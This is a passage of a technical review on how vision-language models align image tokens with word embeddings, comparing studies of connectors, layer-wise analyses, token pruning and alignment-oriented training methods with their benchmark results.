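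Here the hubs made alignment look weaker than it was. They could also make it look stronger, if the hub were a word like "background" that a judge accepts for many patches. A study that relies on nearest neighbours should therefore report how many different words it retrieves, and how often the judge accepts one image's words for a different image. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) reports a similar dependence on the reference data for text alone, with lenses fitted on English and on Chinese text identifying different languages in the same hidden state.

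Subtracting each group's mean also removes the distance between the two groups, which is a large part of the modality gap. A corrected match therefore shows that an image token lies in the same direction from the average image token as a word does from the average word, but the original vectors may still be far apart. The language model receives the uncorrected vectors, so the match is useful to it only if its layers can also discount the means. The update gives corrected figures only for LatentLens, and the word-embedding lookup and the logit lens might also improve with this correction.

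Krojer and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not test whether the matches affect the model's behaviour. When a reviewer asked whether the retrieved words influence the output or are only a side effect, they answered that they did not know. They had compared captions after setting about 30 per cent of the image tokens to zero, either the interpretable ones or the others. Some language models behaved strangely, and they considered the results too preliminary to publish.

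The caption scores suggest that the interpretability of a model's tokens is at least partly separate from its performance. Llama 3 had more interpretable tokens with DINOv2 than with SigLIP (77 per cent against 62), but its captions scored lower (4.5 out of 10 against 7.0). So tokens can match fitting words while lacking the detail that a good caption needs.

### Does the connector or the language model do the aligning?

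In the nine combinations, the language model was frozen and its layers had not yet processed the image tokens at the input, so any match there must come from the encoder and the connector. Matches appeared even with DINOv2, which was trained without text, so the connector must be able to create much of the alignment itself. The connector can be simple, since replacing its three layers with a single matrix lowered the interpretable share by only 0.2 points.

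The order in which the matches appeared during training also suggests that the connector is responsible for them. After 1,000 steps, 67 per cent of image tokens were interpretable in layers 0 and 1, but only 17 per cent were in deeper layers. By step 6,000, 75 per cent were interpretable in both groups of layers. The connector apparently first learned to produce text-like vectors, and later learned to produce vectors that stay text-like through the rest of the model. Training the language model as well raised the share of interpretable tokens by 5.5 percentage points, so the language model can contribute modestly.

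Kim, Ranjan and colleagues came to the opposite view, that the language model gradually translates image tokens into text. They based it partly on the accuracy that their models lost when image tokens could not attend to other tokens. Text tokens could still attend to image tokens, and the small network in each layer still transformed the image tokens. These are the scores with and without that attention, beside those from Fan and colleagues' similar test on LLaVA-1.5-7B:

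| Type of question | Kim, Ranjan and colleagues, 3B | Kim, Ranjan and colleagues, 7B | Fan and colleagues, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 65.9 → 50.2 | 68.5 → 67.0 | 58.7 → 58.7 |
| Reading text | 27.4 → 10.7 | 31.8 → 27.6 | 36.9 → 35.4 |
| Seeing detail | 39.3 → 24.9 | 45.0 → 40.8 | |
| Knowledge | 67.5 → 64.6 | 71.7 → 69.8 | |
| Locating objects | | | 54.0 → 37.2 |
| Hallucination | | | 61.1 → 62.0 |

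The results for the two 7-billion-parameter models agree fairly well. Kim, Ranjan and colleagues' model may show a larger loss on reading text because their tests include charts and infographics. Fan and colleagues' main table and appendix conflict, so their figures here come from the main table, which their discussion supports.

The 3-billion-parameter model was the outlier, losing 61 per cent of its score on reading text and almost 16 points on general questions. Smaller language models may depend more on attention among image tokens, but a training run that went badly could produce the same result. Two model sizes are too few to tell which explanation is right.

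These experiments don't directly measure alignment. The encoder has already let every patch exchange information with every other, so a 7-billion-parameter model can answer most general questions without repeating that exchange. Without it, though, the model seems to lose the ability to relate patches to one another, which matters for drawing a box around an object or reading a word spread over several patches. Even when an image token closely matches the word "dog", the language model may still have to relate that token to others.

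Kim, Ranjan and colleagues also showed that adapting the language model to images helps. They gave image tokens their own copy of the attention weights and trained it with the connector from stage one. For the 3-billion-parameter model, this raised the score on seeing detail from 39.3 to 44.7 and on reading text and charts from 27.4 to 30.4. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 2.2 and 1.1 points, respectively. Weights trained on text evidently don't suit image tokens perfectly, even after the usual fine-tuning.

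Palacios and colleagues looked for alignment in the model's understanding of a whole prompt. They asked the same question twice, once with an image and once with a caption in its place, and recorded the hidden state of the prompt's last token. To compare the two sets of N prompts, they used

Δ = (2/N²) Σ rᵢ.

Here rᵢ is the rank that prompt i's nearest neighbour in the image version has among prompt i's neighbours in the caption version. If these ranks average 50 across 1,000 prompts, Δ is 0.1. For unrelated sets, Δ would be about 1.

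After instruction tuning, the image and caption versions matched best in the middle layers, about 6 to 13 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 8 to 13 in InternVL2 and 16 to 22 in OneVision. Palacios and colleagues then repeated the second training stage, updating only some of the language model's layers. Training only layers 6 to 16 of LLaVA gave 98.9 per cent of the performance of full training, while training all the other layers gave 93.7 per cent. The difference was smaller for OneVision, with 100.4 per cent for layers 8 to 25 and 98.0 per cent for the rest.

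The last token of a prompt is a text token that has collected information from the image, so this result concerns where the model uses the image, and the image tokens could still have been text-like from the start. Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, tested the image tokens more directly in models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. Partway through the language model, they replaced each image token with its version from an earlier layer, then ran the remaining layers. The captions kept nearly the same meaning however far apart the two layers were. When they did the same with text tokens, the captions changed more as the distance grew.

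This suggests that the later layers change little in the image tokens that matters for a caption. However, a caption could score well on similarity of meaning while getting a number or a position wrong. When Ghosh and colleagues removed the image tokens after a given layer, single-token answers stayed fairly accurate even with early removal, but longer answers such as captions needed the image tokens until late in the model.

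The connector therefore seems mainly responsible for making image tokens resemble text, at least in models whose language model stayed frozen. The language model mainly relates the tokens to one another and passes their content to the text. In finished models, this division is less clear. Krojer and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL-7B's image tokens change substantially as they pass through the language model, and their similarity to the starting vector falls from 0.96 to 0.10. That language model had trained on images at length and may have learned to process them further.

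### Answering questions without alignment

In June 2026, Suharitdamrong and colleagues showed that a model can use images without aligning them with text. They compared placing image tokens in the input sequence with two designs that feed image features into the language model layer by layer. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters, they projected the hidden states of image and text tokens at every layer onto the three directions of greatest variation. With image tokens in the sequence, the image and text states started apart and merged by the final layers. In the other two designs, the image vectors stayed separate from text at every layer.

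One of those two designs nevertheless came close to the standard one on most tests and sometimes beat it. It adds image features to the vectors that text tokens attend to, without giving the features a place in the sequence. A model can therefore answer questions about images without merging image features with text, though merging may help it read text in pictures, where the standard design had a clear lead.

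The researchers attribute that lead to fine detail. They treated each layer's image tokens as a grid and removed the most rapid variation between neighbouring positions, much as a blur filter does to a photograph. The standard design lost much more than the others, particularly on documents and charts and when they applied the filter in the middle layers. Scores on general knowledge barely changed. The test supports the idea that the standard design builds up fine detail inside the language model, but it doesn't separate that from the effect of merging with text, since both happen only in the standard design. Also, groups that look merged in a projection onto three directions can still be separate in other directions.

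### Position and colour

All the lookups so far describe image tokens in words, so they can miss properties that have no natural word. In November 2026, Kitano and colleagues analysed image tokens without a vocabulary, using independent component analysis. This method finds directions in a set of vectors along which the values vary independently. Engineers also use it to separate the voices in a recording of several speakers.

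They ran 740 COCO photographs, ten for each of 74 kinds of object, through Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B without any text. At each layer they extracted 740 components and looked at the 100 image tokens that scored highest on each. A component counted as object-related if most of those tokens showed the same kind of object, and as position-related if the tokens came from nearly the same place in their pictures.

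Some components responded to objects, such as broccoli or zebras, and others to positions, such as the upper left or lower right of the picture, whatever was there. In all three models, object components were common in the early layers and rarer in the middle ones. They became more common again in the last layers of LLaVA and Gemma, but not of Qwen. Position components became more common in Qwen's deeper layers and stayed less common in the other two models. Qwen's way of encoding positions may be one reason, but the models differ in too many ways to be sure.

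The evidence on colour is thinner. Kitano and colleagues show components whose strongest tokens are all black regions on different objects, but they don't count how many such components there are. In LatentLens, colour words made up 5 to 6 per cent of matches in the early layers and about 3 per cent in the late ones, and words for shape and texture made up less than 1 per cent. These low percentages may be due as much to the phrases in its collection, which mostly name objects, as to the image tokens.

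If there are as many components as photographs, a component could respond to just one photograph, and its 100 strongest tokens would tend to share an object. To guard against such effects, the researchers repeated the Qwen analysis with 74 and 265 components. The percentages changed, but object components were still more common in the early layers and position components in the deeper ones. The researchers did not test whether altering a component changed the model's answers, so the language model may not use the position information that the analysis finds.

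## Where alignment weakens

### Patches that captions leave out

In the first stage of training, the connector learns only from how well the model predicts a caption. Suppose the caption of a living-room photograph is "a man watching television". Training adjusts the token for the television because it affects the probability of the word "television", but gives no clear meaning to a token for the floor, which hardly affects any word in the caption. The floor token's vector still changes, because the connector applies the same weights to every patch, but those weights are adjusted to represent the man and the television.

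Jiang and colleagues partly blame this for the weak alignment they found in LLaVA-1.5, where many such tokens match meaningless or garbled words. Captions also leave out details of the things they name. *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "A photo of a group of people holding a large flag", which a model can predict without knowing the flag's colour or the number of people.

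Examples can't show how much of the weak alignment comes from thin captions. A direct test would compare the alignment of tokens for things that captions mention with that of tokens for things they leave out. Other results point to further causes. The dead tokens that Fan and colleagues found in LLaVA-1.5 come from the vision encoder, whose training ended before the connector's began. Very few tokens on labelled objects match their label at the input, although captions often mention such objects. Longer captions raised benchmark scores only slightly in Huang and colleagues' work. Such captions name more things but still don't indicate which patch shows which. The connector that Jiang and colleagues trained on labelled patches did much better on localisation.

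*Too Late to Recall* (2025) concludes that image tokens do not fit into the language model's space, but its measurement doesn't establish this. The researchers sampled 10,000 image tokens from each of three LLaVA-type models and found that nearly all their cosine similarities with the language model's word embeddings were close to zero. Most words have nothing to do with a given patch, so most similarities should be close to zero even for a well-aligned token. Lee and colleagues found that even text tokens are nearly at right angles to one another. A more useful test would check whether the few fitting words have higher similarities than the rest, which this distribution doesn't show.

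### Losing touch with the question

*Rethinking Visual Token Reduction in LVLMs Under Cross-Modal Misalignment* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) argues that alignment at the input also fades as image and text tokens mix inside the language model. The paper infers this from methods that delete image tokens to save computing.

PyramidDrop deletes image tokens in stages, keeping those that the last token of the question attends to most. If image and text stay aligned, this should pick out the relevant parts of the picture. Xu and colleagues replaced the question's attention with attention among image tokens, while deleting the same number of tokens at the same layers. They tested both versions on LLaVA-1.5-7B. With 192 of the 576 image tokens left, choosing by image attention did better on all four benchmarks, and its lead generally grew at 128 and 64 tokens.

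They then built a complete method, VisionDrop, on the same principle. It also deletes tokens in the vision encoder and merges some of the less important ones instead of discarding them. The table gives the share of the full model's performance that each method kept, averaged over nine benchmarks.

| Method | How it chooses tokens | 192 tokens | 128 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidDrop | Attention from the question | 96.1% | 94.0% | 84.2% |
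| SparseVLM | Attention between text and image | 98.6% | 97.8% | 92.1% |
| VisionDrop | Attention among image tokens | 98.8% | 97.8% | 95.2% |

SparseVLM also relies on text, yet it matches VisionDrop until pruning becomes severe, so PyramidDrop's weakness must come partly from how it uses the text.

Xu and colleagues give three reasons why the question is a poor guide:

- A language model's last token tends to attend to tokens just before it. The tokens that survive deletion therefore cluster at the bottom of the picture, which comes last in the sequence.
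- The last token turns into a blend of image and text content and no longer represents the question alone.
- Putting the image into one sequence with the text weakens the information about where things are.

The example of tokens clustering at the bottom comes from the language model's second layer, where little mixing has happened, so it can't result from alignment fading with depth. The main experiment compares two selection rules at the same layers. It shows that the last token's attention is an unreliable guide to which image tokens matter, but it doesn't show that image tokens match text less well in deeper layers.

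### Losing the encoder's detail

Yoon and colleagues measured a different loss by comparing the hidden states of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens with CLIP's original patch embeddings. They used a score called CKNNA, which is high when items that are close together in one set of vectors are also close together in the other. The similarity dropped sharply after the early layers, recovered slightly in the middle ones and stayed low in the deep ones. LLaVA-NeXT showed a similar decline. In their view, a model trained only on text output keeps the visual details that help it predict the next word and discards the rest.

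To counter this, they added a second term to the loss during instruction training. A small perceptron P converts the hidden state hᵢ of each image token at one layer into the format of a vision model, and the new term rewards similarity to that model's vector yᵢ for the same patch:

L = L_text − λ · (1/N) Σ cos(P(hᵢ), yᵢ).

N is the number of image tokens and λ is 0.5. The vision model stays frozen, and the extra term adds about 3 per cent to training time. The researchers applied the term at layer 16 of 32, and also tried adding image features back into that layer directly. The scores below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B. CV-Bench tests counts and positions, and MMVP tests visual differences that CLIP tends to miss.

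| Change at layer 16 | POPE | CV-Bench | MMVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 56.8 | 28.2 |
| Add the connector's output again | 87.2 | 57.5 | 26.7 |
| Add CLIP's patch embeddings through a new adapter | 85.5 | 53.6 | 19.3 |
| Loss term towards the connector's output | 87.0 | 57.2 | 28.5 |
| Loss term towards CLIP's patch embeddings | 88.1 | 59.5 | 29.3 |
| Loss term towards DINOv2's vectors | 88.3 | 59.7 | 33.3 |

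Adding CLIP's raw features hurt performance, probably because they had not passed through the trained connector and the language model could not use them. But CLIP's features worked better than the connector's output as a target for the loss term. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the connector had already lost some detail, but the 2.3-point difference on CV-Bench is small and could have other causes.

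The version with DINOv2 became their standard method. They also tried it with a different encoder, a different language model and a 13-billion-parameter model. Across the four combinations, MMVP scores rose by 2.6 to 5.5 points and CV-Bench scores by 1.5 to 3.8. Scores on general benchmarks changed less.

The term's effect depends heavily on the layer. Applying it at layer 20 or later left both CV-Bench and MMVP scores below the baseline, and applying it to layers 14 to 18 together cut them to 49.6 and 22.6. The researchers chose layer 16 and DINOv2 by comparing scores on the same benchmarks they report, so the gains for LLaVA-1.5-7B are probably somewhat inflated, and the other three combinations are a fairer test.

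DINOv2 also adds information that CLIP never had, so its larger gains don't show that the language model was discarding CLIP's detail. The version that pulls towards CLIP's own features tests that better. It improved all three scores in the table but lowered the score on MME, a general benchmark, from 1,650 to 1,548.

### Closer to text and further from the encoder

Yoon and colleagues compare image states with the vision encoder, while Huang and colleagues and Palacios and colleagues compare them with text. A hidden state can move away from the vision encoder's representations while moving closer to text, so a loss of visual information with depth is compatible with the evidence that image and text states converge towards the middle layers.

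Suppose an image token is (3, 4), where the first number says how strongly it points towards the word "flag" and the second encodes the flag's colour. Its cosine similarity with "flag", at (1, 0), is 0.6. Now consider two things that the layers might do:

| Hidden state | Similarity to "flag" | Similarity to the starting vector | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), at the start | 0.60 | 1.00 | Present |
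| (12, 4) | 0.95 | 0.82 | Present |
| (3, 0) | 1.00 | 0.60 | Lost |

In both cases the token becomes more like the word and less like its starting vector, but it loses the colour in only one. A drop in similarity to the encoder therefore can't show that detail has been lost. CKNNA has the same limitation, since neighbours can change without any loss of detail. Kitano and colleagues interpret such changes more constructively, suggesting that training on images may shape how a language model organises objects and positions across its layers.

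In the frozen language models Krojer and colleagues studied, by contrast, image tokens often changed little up to the middle layers. The sharp early drop Yoon and colleagues found may be due to LLaVA-1.5's instruction training, or to the difference between the measures. Image tokens with large norms share a large common component, so their cosine similarity stays high even when the smaller part that distinguishes one patch from another changes a lot.

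### Subjects outside the training data

LLaVA-1.5 was trained mostly on everyday pictures and does badly on specialist ones. Developers can adapt such a model by training only the connector or by training the language model as well. In *Cross-Modal Projection in Multimodal LLMs Doesn't Really Project Visual Attributes*, Verma, Choi and colleagues (2024) used both approaches to find out which part learns the new visual features.

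Researchers adapted LLaVA-1.5-7B to four sets of labelled images: leaf diseases, surface textures, skin diseases, and disaster pictures that humanitarian organisations need to sort. The model had to choose a label from a list. After each kind of training, the researchers also trained a small classifier to predict the labels from the connector's output. If the connector had learned to extract the relevant features, this classifier should have improved. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the classes. F1 runs up to 100 and balances missed cases against false alarms.

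| Images (number of classes) | Model, original | Model, connector trained | Model, both trained | Classifier, original | Classifier, connector trained | Classifier, both trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf diseases (17) | 10.6 | 22.2 | 59.8 | 57.0 | 41.3 | 53.5 |
| Textures (47) | 18.8 | 45.1 | 74.5 | 64.0 | 47.4 | 62.1 |
| Skin diseases (23) | 6.6 | 29.3 | 49.5 | 31.1 | 21.8 | 25.3 |
| Disasters (4) | 51.7 | 62.3 | 79.5 | 75.0 | 60.3 | 72.4 |

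Training the connector alone improved the model on all four sets, and training the language model as well improved it far more. The classifier got worse every time. Verma and colleagues conclude that the language model identifies the new features, even when its weights stay frozen and only the connector changes. They argue that the connector learns to make better use of what the language model already knows.

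Their results support part of this. A small classifier could name leaf diseases from the original connector's output far better than the model could (57.0 against 10.6), so the output already contained much of the relevant information. The main obstacle was that the language model failed to use it. A year later, Chandhok and colleagues used probes to show the same for bird species.

The falling classifier scores are less informative. When both parts had trained, the model beat the classifier on all four sets and scored almost twice as high on skin diseases. The model gets information about the picture only from the image tokens, so these must have contained more than the classifier could extract. A lower classifier score may mean that the information moved into a form that is harder for a small network to read. When only the connector trained, every gain came from its new weights, whatever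 knowledge they drew on. The study therefore shows that the connector's output didn't become easier to classify, but it doesn't show that the connector learned nothing about the new subjects.

Verma and colleagues tested only LLaVA-1.5, which has a two-layer connector. Jung, Yu and Shim (2025) note in *Prompt the Unseen* that nobody had systematically tested how well connectors generalise to visual concepts missing from their training, and they propose a benchmark for this.

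### The same text as words and as a picture

It is hard to say what an image token from a photograph should mean. For a picture of printed text, the intended meaning is known exactly, because the same words can also be given to the model as text tokens. A well-aligned model should respond the same way to both.

In *Same Semantics, Different Paths* (August 2026), Liang, Wang and colleagues compared how well Qwen3-VL-8B handles long documents given as text and as pictures. Turning the documents into pictures is meant to save computing, and in their setup it cut an average input from 20,673 tokens to 8,145 and halved the processing time. They used VTCBench, which tests finding a planted fact in a long text (retrieval), drawing inferences from long passages (reasoning) and recalling details of a long conversation (memory). The model's total score was 55.6 with text documents and 35.1 with pictures.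 The question itself was always text.

The researchers argue that the vision encoder responds more to how text looks than to its content. To test this, they kept the words the same and changed the fonts, colours and spacing. The total score for shorter documents fell from 39.6 to 37.8 with mild changes, 34.9 with moderate ones and 29.9 with severe ones. Retrieval fell from 83.7 to 60.1. But severe changes could alter the font size by five pixels from the normal 12, and seven-pixel letters are harder to read, so some of the loss may come from legibility rather than style.

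Their remedy, SPIRAL, uses the model's own behaviour on text to train its behaviour on pictures. They tested two versions.

The first works word by word. The model answers from the picture, and at each step the training compares its probabilities for the next token with those it would give after reading the text. The loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p_picture · log(p_picture / p_text),

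summed over the possible next tokens. Suppose a document contains the digit 8. From the text, the model gives 8 a probability of 0.9 and 3 a probability of 0.1, but from the picture it gives each 0.5. The loss is 0.51. If training moves the picture's probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the loss falls to 0.04.

The other version compares whole answers. It takes one answer the model gave from the text and one it gave from the picture, and trains the model to prefer the text-based answer when it has only the picture.

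| Qwen3-VL-8B | Retrieval | Reasoning | Memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents as text | 99.2 | 37.3 | 30.4 | 55.6 |
| Documents as pictures | 74.5 | 6.0 | 24.9 | 35.1 |
| Pictures, after word-by-word training | 89.3 | 40.7 | 32.0 | 54.0 |
| Pictures, after whole-answer training | 83.0 | 44.2 | 34.1 | 53.8 |

Training closed 92 per cent of the gap in the total. It also made the model less sensitive to restyling, so that severe changes lowered its score by less than 3 points. The paper reports that the untrained model lost 14.9 points in this comparison but 9.7 in the earlier test.

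Some of the improvement probably comes from practice at the tasks. The training examples closely resembled VTCBench's three tasks, and the researchers left out those that the model had answered wrongly from text. This would explain why reasoning and memory from pictures ended up better than the original model's scores from text. Four other benchmarks give a better estimate of how far the method aligns pictures of text with text in general. On these, the better of the two versions closed between a fifth and just over half of the gap between picture and text scores. On LongBench, for example, the picture score rose from 34.6 to 38.0, while the text score was 51.8. On a second model, InternVL3.5-8B, the VTCBench total rose from 13.5 to 22.6.

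Liang, Wang and colleagues also used the word-by-word method to train parts of Qwen3-VL separately. On the shorter documents, the total rose from 39.6 to 45.0 when they trained only the vision encoder, to 52.2 when they trained only the language model, and to 55.6 when they trained both. They conclude that the misalignment lies mainly in the language model. However, their results, like those of Verma and colleagues, show where training helps most. The language model has far more weights to adjust, so it may be able to compensate for a fault that began in the encoder or the connector.

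### Disturbing the image tokens

In *Understanding the Visual Projection Space of Multimodal LLMs*, Jeong and Song tested how much answers depend on the image tokens by making controlled changes to the connector's output in LLaVA, BLIP-2 and Kosmos-2. They found that the connector's vectors lie in a narrow cone with few dominant directions. They also found that, depending on the model's design, these vectors either dominate the output or leave the language model more freedom to depart from them. Alignment at the input therefore doesn't determine how strongly an image influences the answer.

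Yoon and colleagues randomly shuffled the patch embeddings before the connector, so that the language model received the pieces of the image in the wrong places. They asked it 788 questions about spatial relationships.

| Vision encoder | Training | Correct, normal order | Correct, shuffled | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Standard | 400 | 374 | 6.5% |
| CLIP | With the extra loss term | 414 | 360 | 13.0% |
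| SigLIP 2 | Standard | 374 | 353 | 5.6% |
| SigLIP 2 | With the extra loss term | 436 | 353 | 19.0% |

The standard models barely used token order, even for questions about where things are. The models trained with the extra term depended on it more, and shuffling the tokens eliminated their advantage. But shuffling doesn't remove all information about position, because the encoder has already added some to each patch embedding. The standard models may have relied on that.

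Small changes to a picture can also cause errors. In *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well 21 models recognised objects and the direction of arrows when the position, size, orientation or background changed. LLaVA-1.5 named only 5.6 per cent of objects correctly across positions, and GPT-4o 31.5 per cent. Most models were more accurate near the edges of the picture than in the centre. The researchers attribute the errors mainly to weak alignment between image and text, which they blame more on the models' design than on a lack of training data.

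There are reasons to be cautious about this study's numbers. One part of its robustness score is 1 minus the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the variations, so a model that always fails gets a perfect mark on that part. LLaVA-1.5 has an overall robustness of 95.5 for object positions despite its 5.6 per cent accuracy. Two unrelated models, InternVL-Mono and Llama 3.2 11B, also have identical results in all eight accuracy columns, which suggests an error in the table. Moving an object changes the encoder's output as well as the connector's, so poor results alone don't show that alignment is at fault.

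Deliberate attacks exploit this sensitivity. In *The Security Threat of Compressed Projectors in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that models with token-compressing connectors are easier to attack than those that keep every token. Models with compressing connectors also lose accuracy on fine detail.

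## Training the connector to match language more closely

If weak alignment holds multimodal models back, a connector that matches language more closely should produce a better model. Several teams have tested this by building such connectors and comparing them with ordinary ones, which is a more direct test than measuring finished models.

### Pulling objects towards their labels

Captions don't indicate which patch shows which thing, so Jiang and colleagues created training data that does. They ran three existing vision models over the 558,000 images from LLaVA-1.5's first training stage. Recognize Anything lists the objects in a picture, Grounding DINO draws a box around each one, and Segment Anything turns each box into a mask that follows the object's outline. For example, a photograph whose caption mentions a canyon wall and water got masks labelled "water" and "cliff". The dataset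 has 2.3 million labelled regions and 33,500 different labels.

During the first training stage they added a second term to the caption loss. For each object, v is the average of the image tokens whose patches lie at least half inside the mask, and t is the average word embedding of the label:

L = L_caption + β · (1 − (1/P) Σ cos(v, t)).

The sum runs over the P objects in the image, and β rises from 0 to 5 during the stage. The extra term takes little compute because it needs only the word embeddings, not the rest of the language model. The second training stage is the same as LLaVA-1.5's.

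The new connector's localisation score, which measures how well a label picks out its object's patches, rose from 0.142 to 0.279. The cosine similarity between image tokens and the right label rose from 0.07 to 0.56, and the drop in entropy across the connector grew from 2.80 to 3.84. The first two gains are unsurprising, because the extra term rewards almost exactly what those measures capture. Benchmarks are a better test of whether the model improved:

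| Benchmark | Standard training | Patch-aligned training |
|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO, validation set | 56.2 | 66.0 |
| RefCOCO+, validation set | 50.0 | 58.5 |
| OK-VQA | 53.4 | 58.3 |
| VizWiz | 50.0 | 52.3 |
| GQA | 62.0 | 63.0 |
| MMMU | 35.3 | 36.6 |
| MMBench | 64.0 | 63.1 |

RefCOCO+ is a variant of RefCOCO, OK-VQA contains questions that need outside knowledge, and MMMU consists of university-level problems. The largest gains were in drawing boxes around objects. Most other scores rose by a point or two, and the MMBench score fell slightly.

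The pattern fits the new data, which trains the connector on where things are in an image, but it has two possible explanations. Placing image tokens near the right words may help in itself, or the model may benefit from 2.3 million location labels that the standard version never received. One could separate the two by giving the standard model the same labels in another form, for instance by training it to name the object in a given box, but Jiang and colleagues did not run this comparison.

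The researchers repeated the experiment with a different language model and a different connector. The scores below are averages over all eight test sets of RefCOCO and its two variants.

| Set-up | Standard | Patch-aligned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, two-layer perceptron | 51.7 | 59.9 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two-layer perceptron | 60.7 | 62.4 | 1.7 |
| C-Abstractor with 256 image tokens | 52.9 | 55.0 | 2.1 |

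Patch-aligned training raised the score on the RefCOCO validation set by almost 10 points with Vicuna, but by only 2 with Llama 3.1 (66.3 to 68.3). Under standard training, replacing Vicuna with Llama 3.1 added 9 points on average, slightly more than the average gain from patch-aligned training with Vicuna. A stronger language model may be better at using poorly aligned image tokens, which would fit the view of Kim, Ranjan and colleagues that the language model does much of the translating itself.

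A weak starting point can't be the whole explanation, because the C-Abstractor model also started low and gained only 2 points. Its image tokens combine several patches, so the masks may fit them less well. Jiang and colleagues don't report localisation scores for the two variants, so we can't tell whether alignment improved less in them or improved as much but helped less. For other models, a gain of about 2 points is the safer estimate.

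### Building image tokens out of word embeddings

*AlignVLM* describes a connector whose output can't leave the region that word embeddings occupy. It computes a weight for every entry in the vocabulary and returns the weighted average of the word embeddings e:

p = softmax(LayerNorm(W₂ · LayerNorm(W₁ · v)))

image token = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + p_V e_V.

W₁ maps the patch embedding v to a vector as wide as the language model's own. W₂ has one row per vocabulary entry and starts as a copy of the matrix the language model uses to score the next token. LayerNorm rescales a vector, and the softmax produces positive weights that sum to 1.

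The vocabulary in the matching-pursuit example has three words: television = (1, 0), white = (0, 1) and screen = (0.6, 0.8). Weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0 give the image token (0.7, 0.3). No weights can give (3, 1), the token in that example, because a weighted average is never longer than the longest vector in it. This connector therefore removes the difference in length between LLaVA-1.5's image tokens and its word embeddings.

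The restriction on direction is looser. Llama 3 has 128,000 vocabulary entries but only a few thousand coordinates per vector, so weighted averages can vary in practically every direction within the region. An image token can lie inside the region without resembling any particular word.

The researchers compared four connectors on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, using the same training data and nine benchmarks about documents, tables and charts:

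| Connector | DocVQA | ChartQA | TextVQA | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-based resampler | 69.1 | 65.2 | 51.3 | 50.7 |
| Perceptron | 71.5 | 66.5 | 53.6 | 53.1 |
| Ovis | 74.7 | 67.9 | 52.6 | 54.7 |
| Average of word embeddings | 79.6 | 71.9 | 57.4 | 58.8 |

The new connector scored highest on all nine benchmarks, 5.8 points above the perceptron on average. Ovis also outputs weighted averages, but of a table of vectors that it learns from scratch, and it beat the perceptron by only 1.7 points. Most of the new connector's gain therefore seems to depend on using the language model's own word embeddings, though some could come from giving W₂ a trained starting point, which Ovis lacks.

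Photographs are a harder test for this design than documents because a picture of a floor, unlike a picture of a printed word, has no obvious word to match. Liao and colleagues built a nearly identical connector, LangBridge, and trained it with LLaVA-1.5's recipe. To keep it small, they used only 19,200 common words.

| Language model | Connector | GQA | TextVQA | MMBench | MM-Vet | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
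| Llama 3 8B | Perceptron | 63.2 | 55.7 | 71.0 | 31.0 | 1,736 |
| | LangBridge | 64.0 | 56.6 | 72.6 | 31.1 | 1,775 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Perceptron | 62.7 | 57.8 | 73.8 | 34.8 | 1,939 |
| | LangBridge | 62.9 | 57.8 | 73.8 | 36.7 | 1,874 |

The two connectors perform about equally well. The subject matter can't fully explain the contrast with AlignVLM, because TextVQA tests reading text, and LangBridge gained at most one point on it while AlignVLM gained almost four. The training also differed, since AlignVLM trained the encoder, connector and language model together from the start, on 8.1 million captioned images and then on a large collection of documents. The advantage of word averages may depend on that training.

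A practical advantage of LangBridge, however, is that a developer can move it to another language model by swapping in that model's embeddings. This is possible because its weights refer to words that the Llama and Qwen vocabularies share. Liao and colleagues trained it with the half-billion-parameter Qwen2, then attached it to Llama 3 8B and ran only the second training stage. The result scored 64.1 on GQA and 56.7 on TextVQA, about a point more on each than a perceptron that had gone through both stages with Llama. This suggests that the weights mean something similar in both language models, but it isn't conclusive, because the second stage trains the connector further and the paper doesn't include a version that starts that stage with random weights.

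The weights do not simply describe the patches, though. In AlignVLM's tests on small crops of documents, the connector assigned mostly punctuation marks to white areas. AlignVLM suggests that the model reuses punctuation to represent blank space, since both separate pieces of text.

They also averaged the weights over all patches of 100 documents and found that no word received more than 0.0118. They took this to mean that a patch can't be reduced to a few words, but the average doesn't show how many words a single patch uses. It would look much the same if every patch put all its weight on one word and different patches chose different words.

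### Making image tokens readable to a text autoencoder

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, matched image tokens to text inside the language model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a language model's hidden states as sums of a few directions from a very large set. Many of these directions each respond to a single idea, such as dogs, so researchers can label them in words.

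Their method, VISTA, uses autoencoders that other researchers had trained on text alone. It adds a term to the loss for how badly these autoencoders rebuild the hidden states h of the image tokens:

L = L_caption + (1/|M|) Σ ‖SAE(h) − h‖².

The sum runs over a set M of layers, in practice the first five. The connector is a single matrix. Both training stages change only its weights, so any difference in scores must come from the connector.

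Without the extra term, the autoencoders rebuilt image tokens poorly in the early layers of Google's Gemma 2 models and about as well as text only near the end. In Llama 3.1 8B, they rebuilt image tokens poorly at every layer. With the extra term, they rebuilt image tokens nearly as well as text from the first layer in all three language models. The effect also held for 500 sketches, paintings and clip-art images, which were unlike the training photographs. The reconstruction error on these images was 6.49 for image tokens and 6.92 for text.

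Training can lower this error without improving the meaning of the tokens. If an autoencoder's error is a tenth of a token vector's length, the squared error is 16 for a vector of length 40 and 0.01 for a vector of length 1. If the standard connector produces very long vectors, shortening them would remove most of the error.

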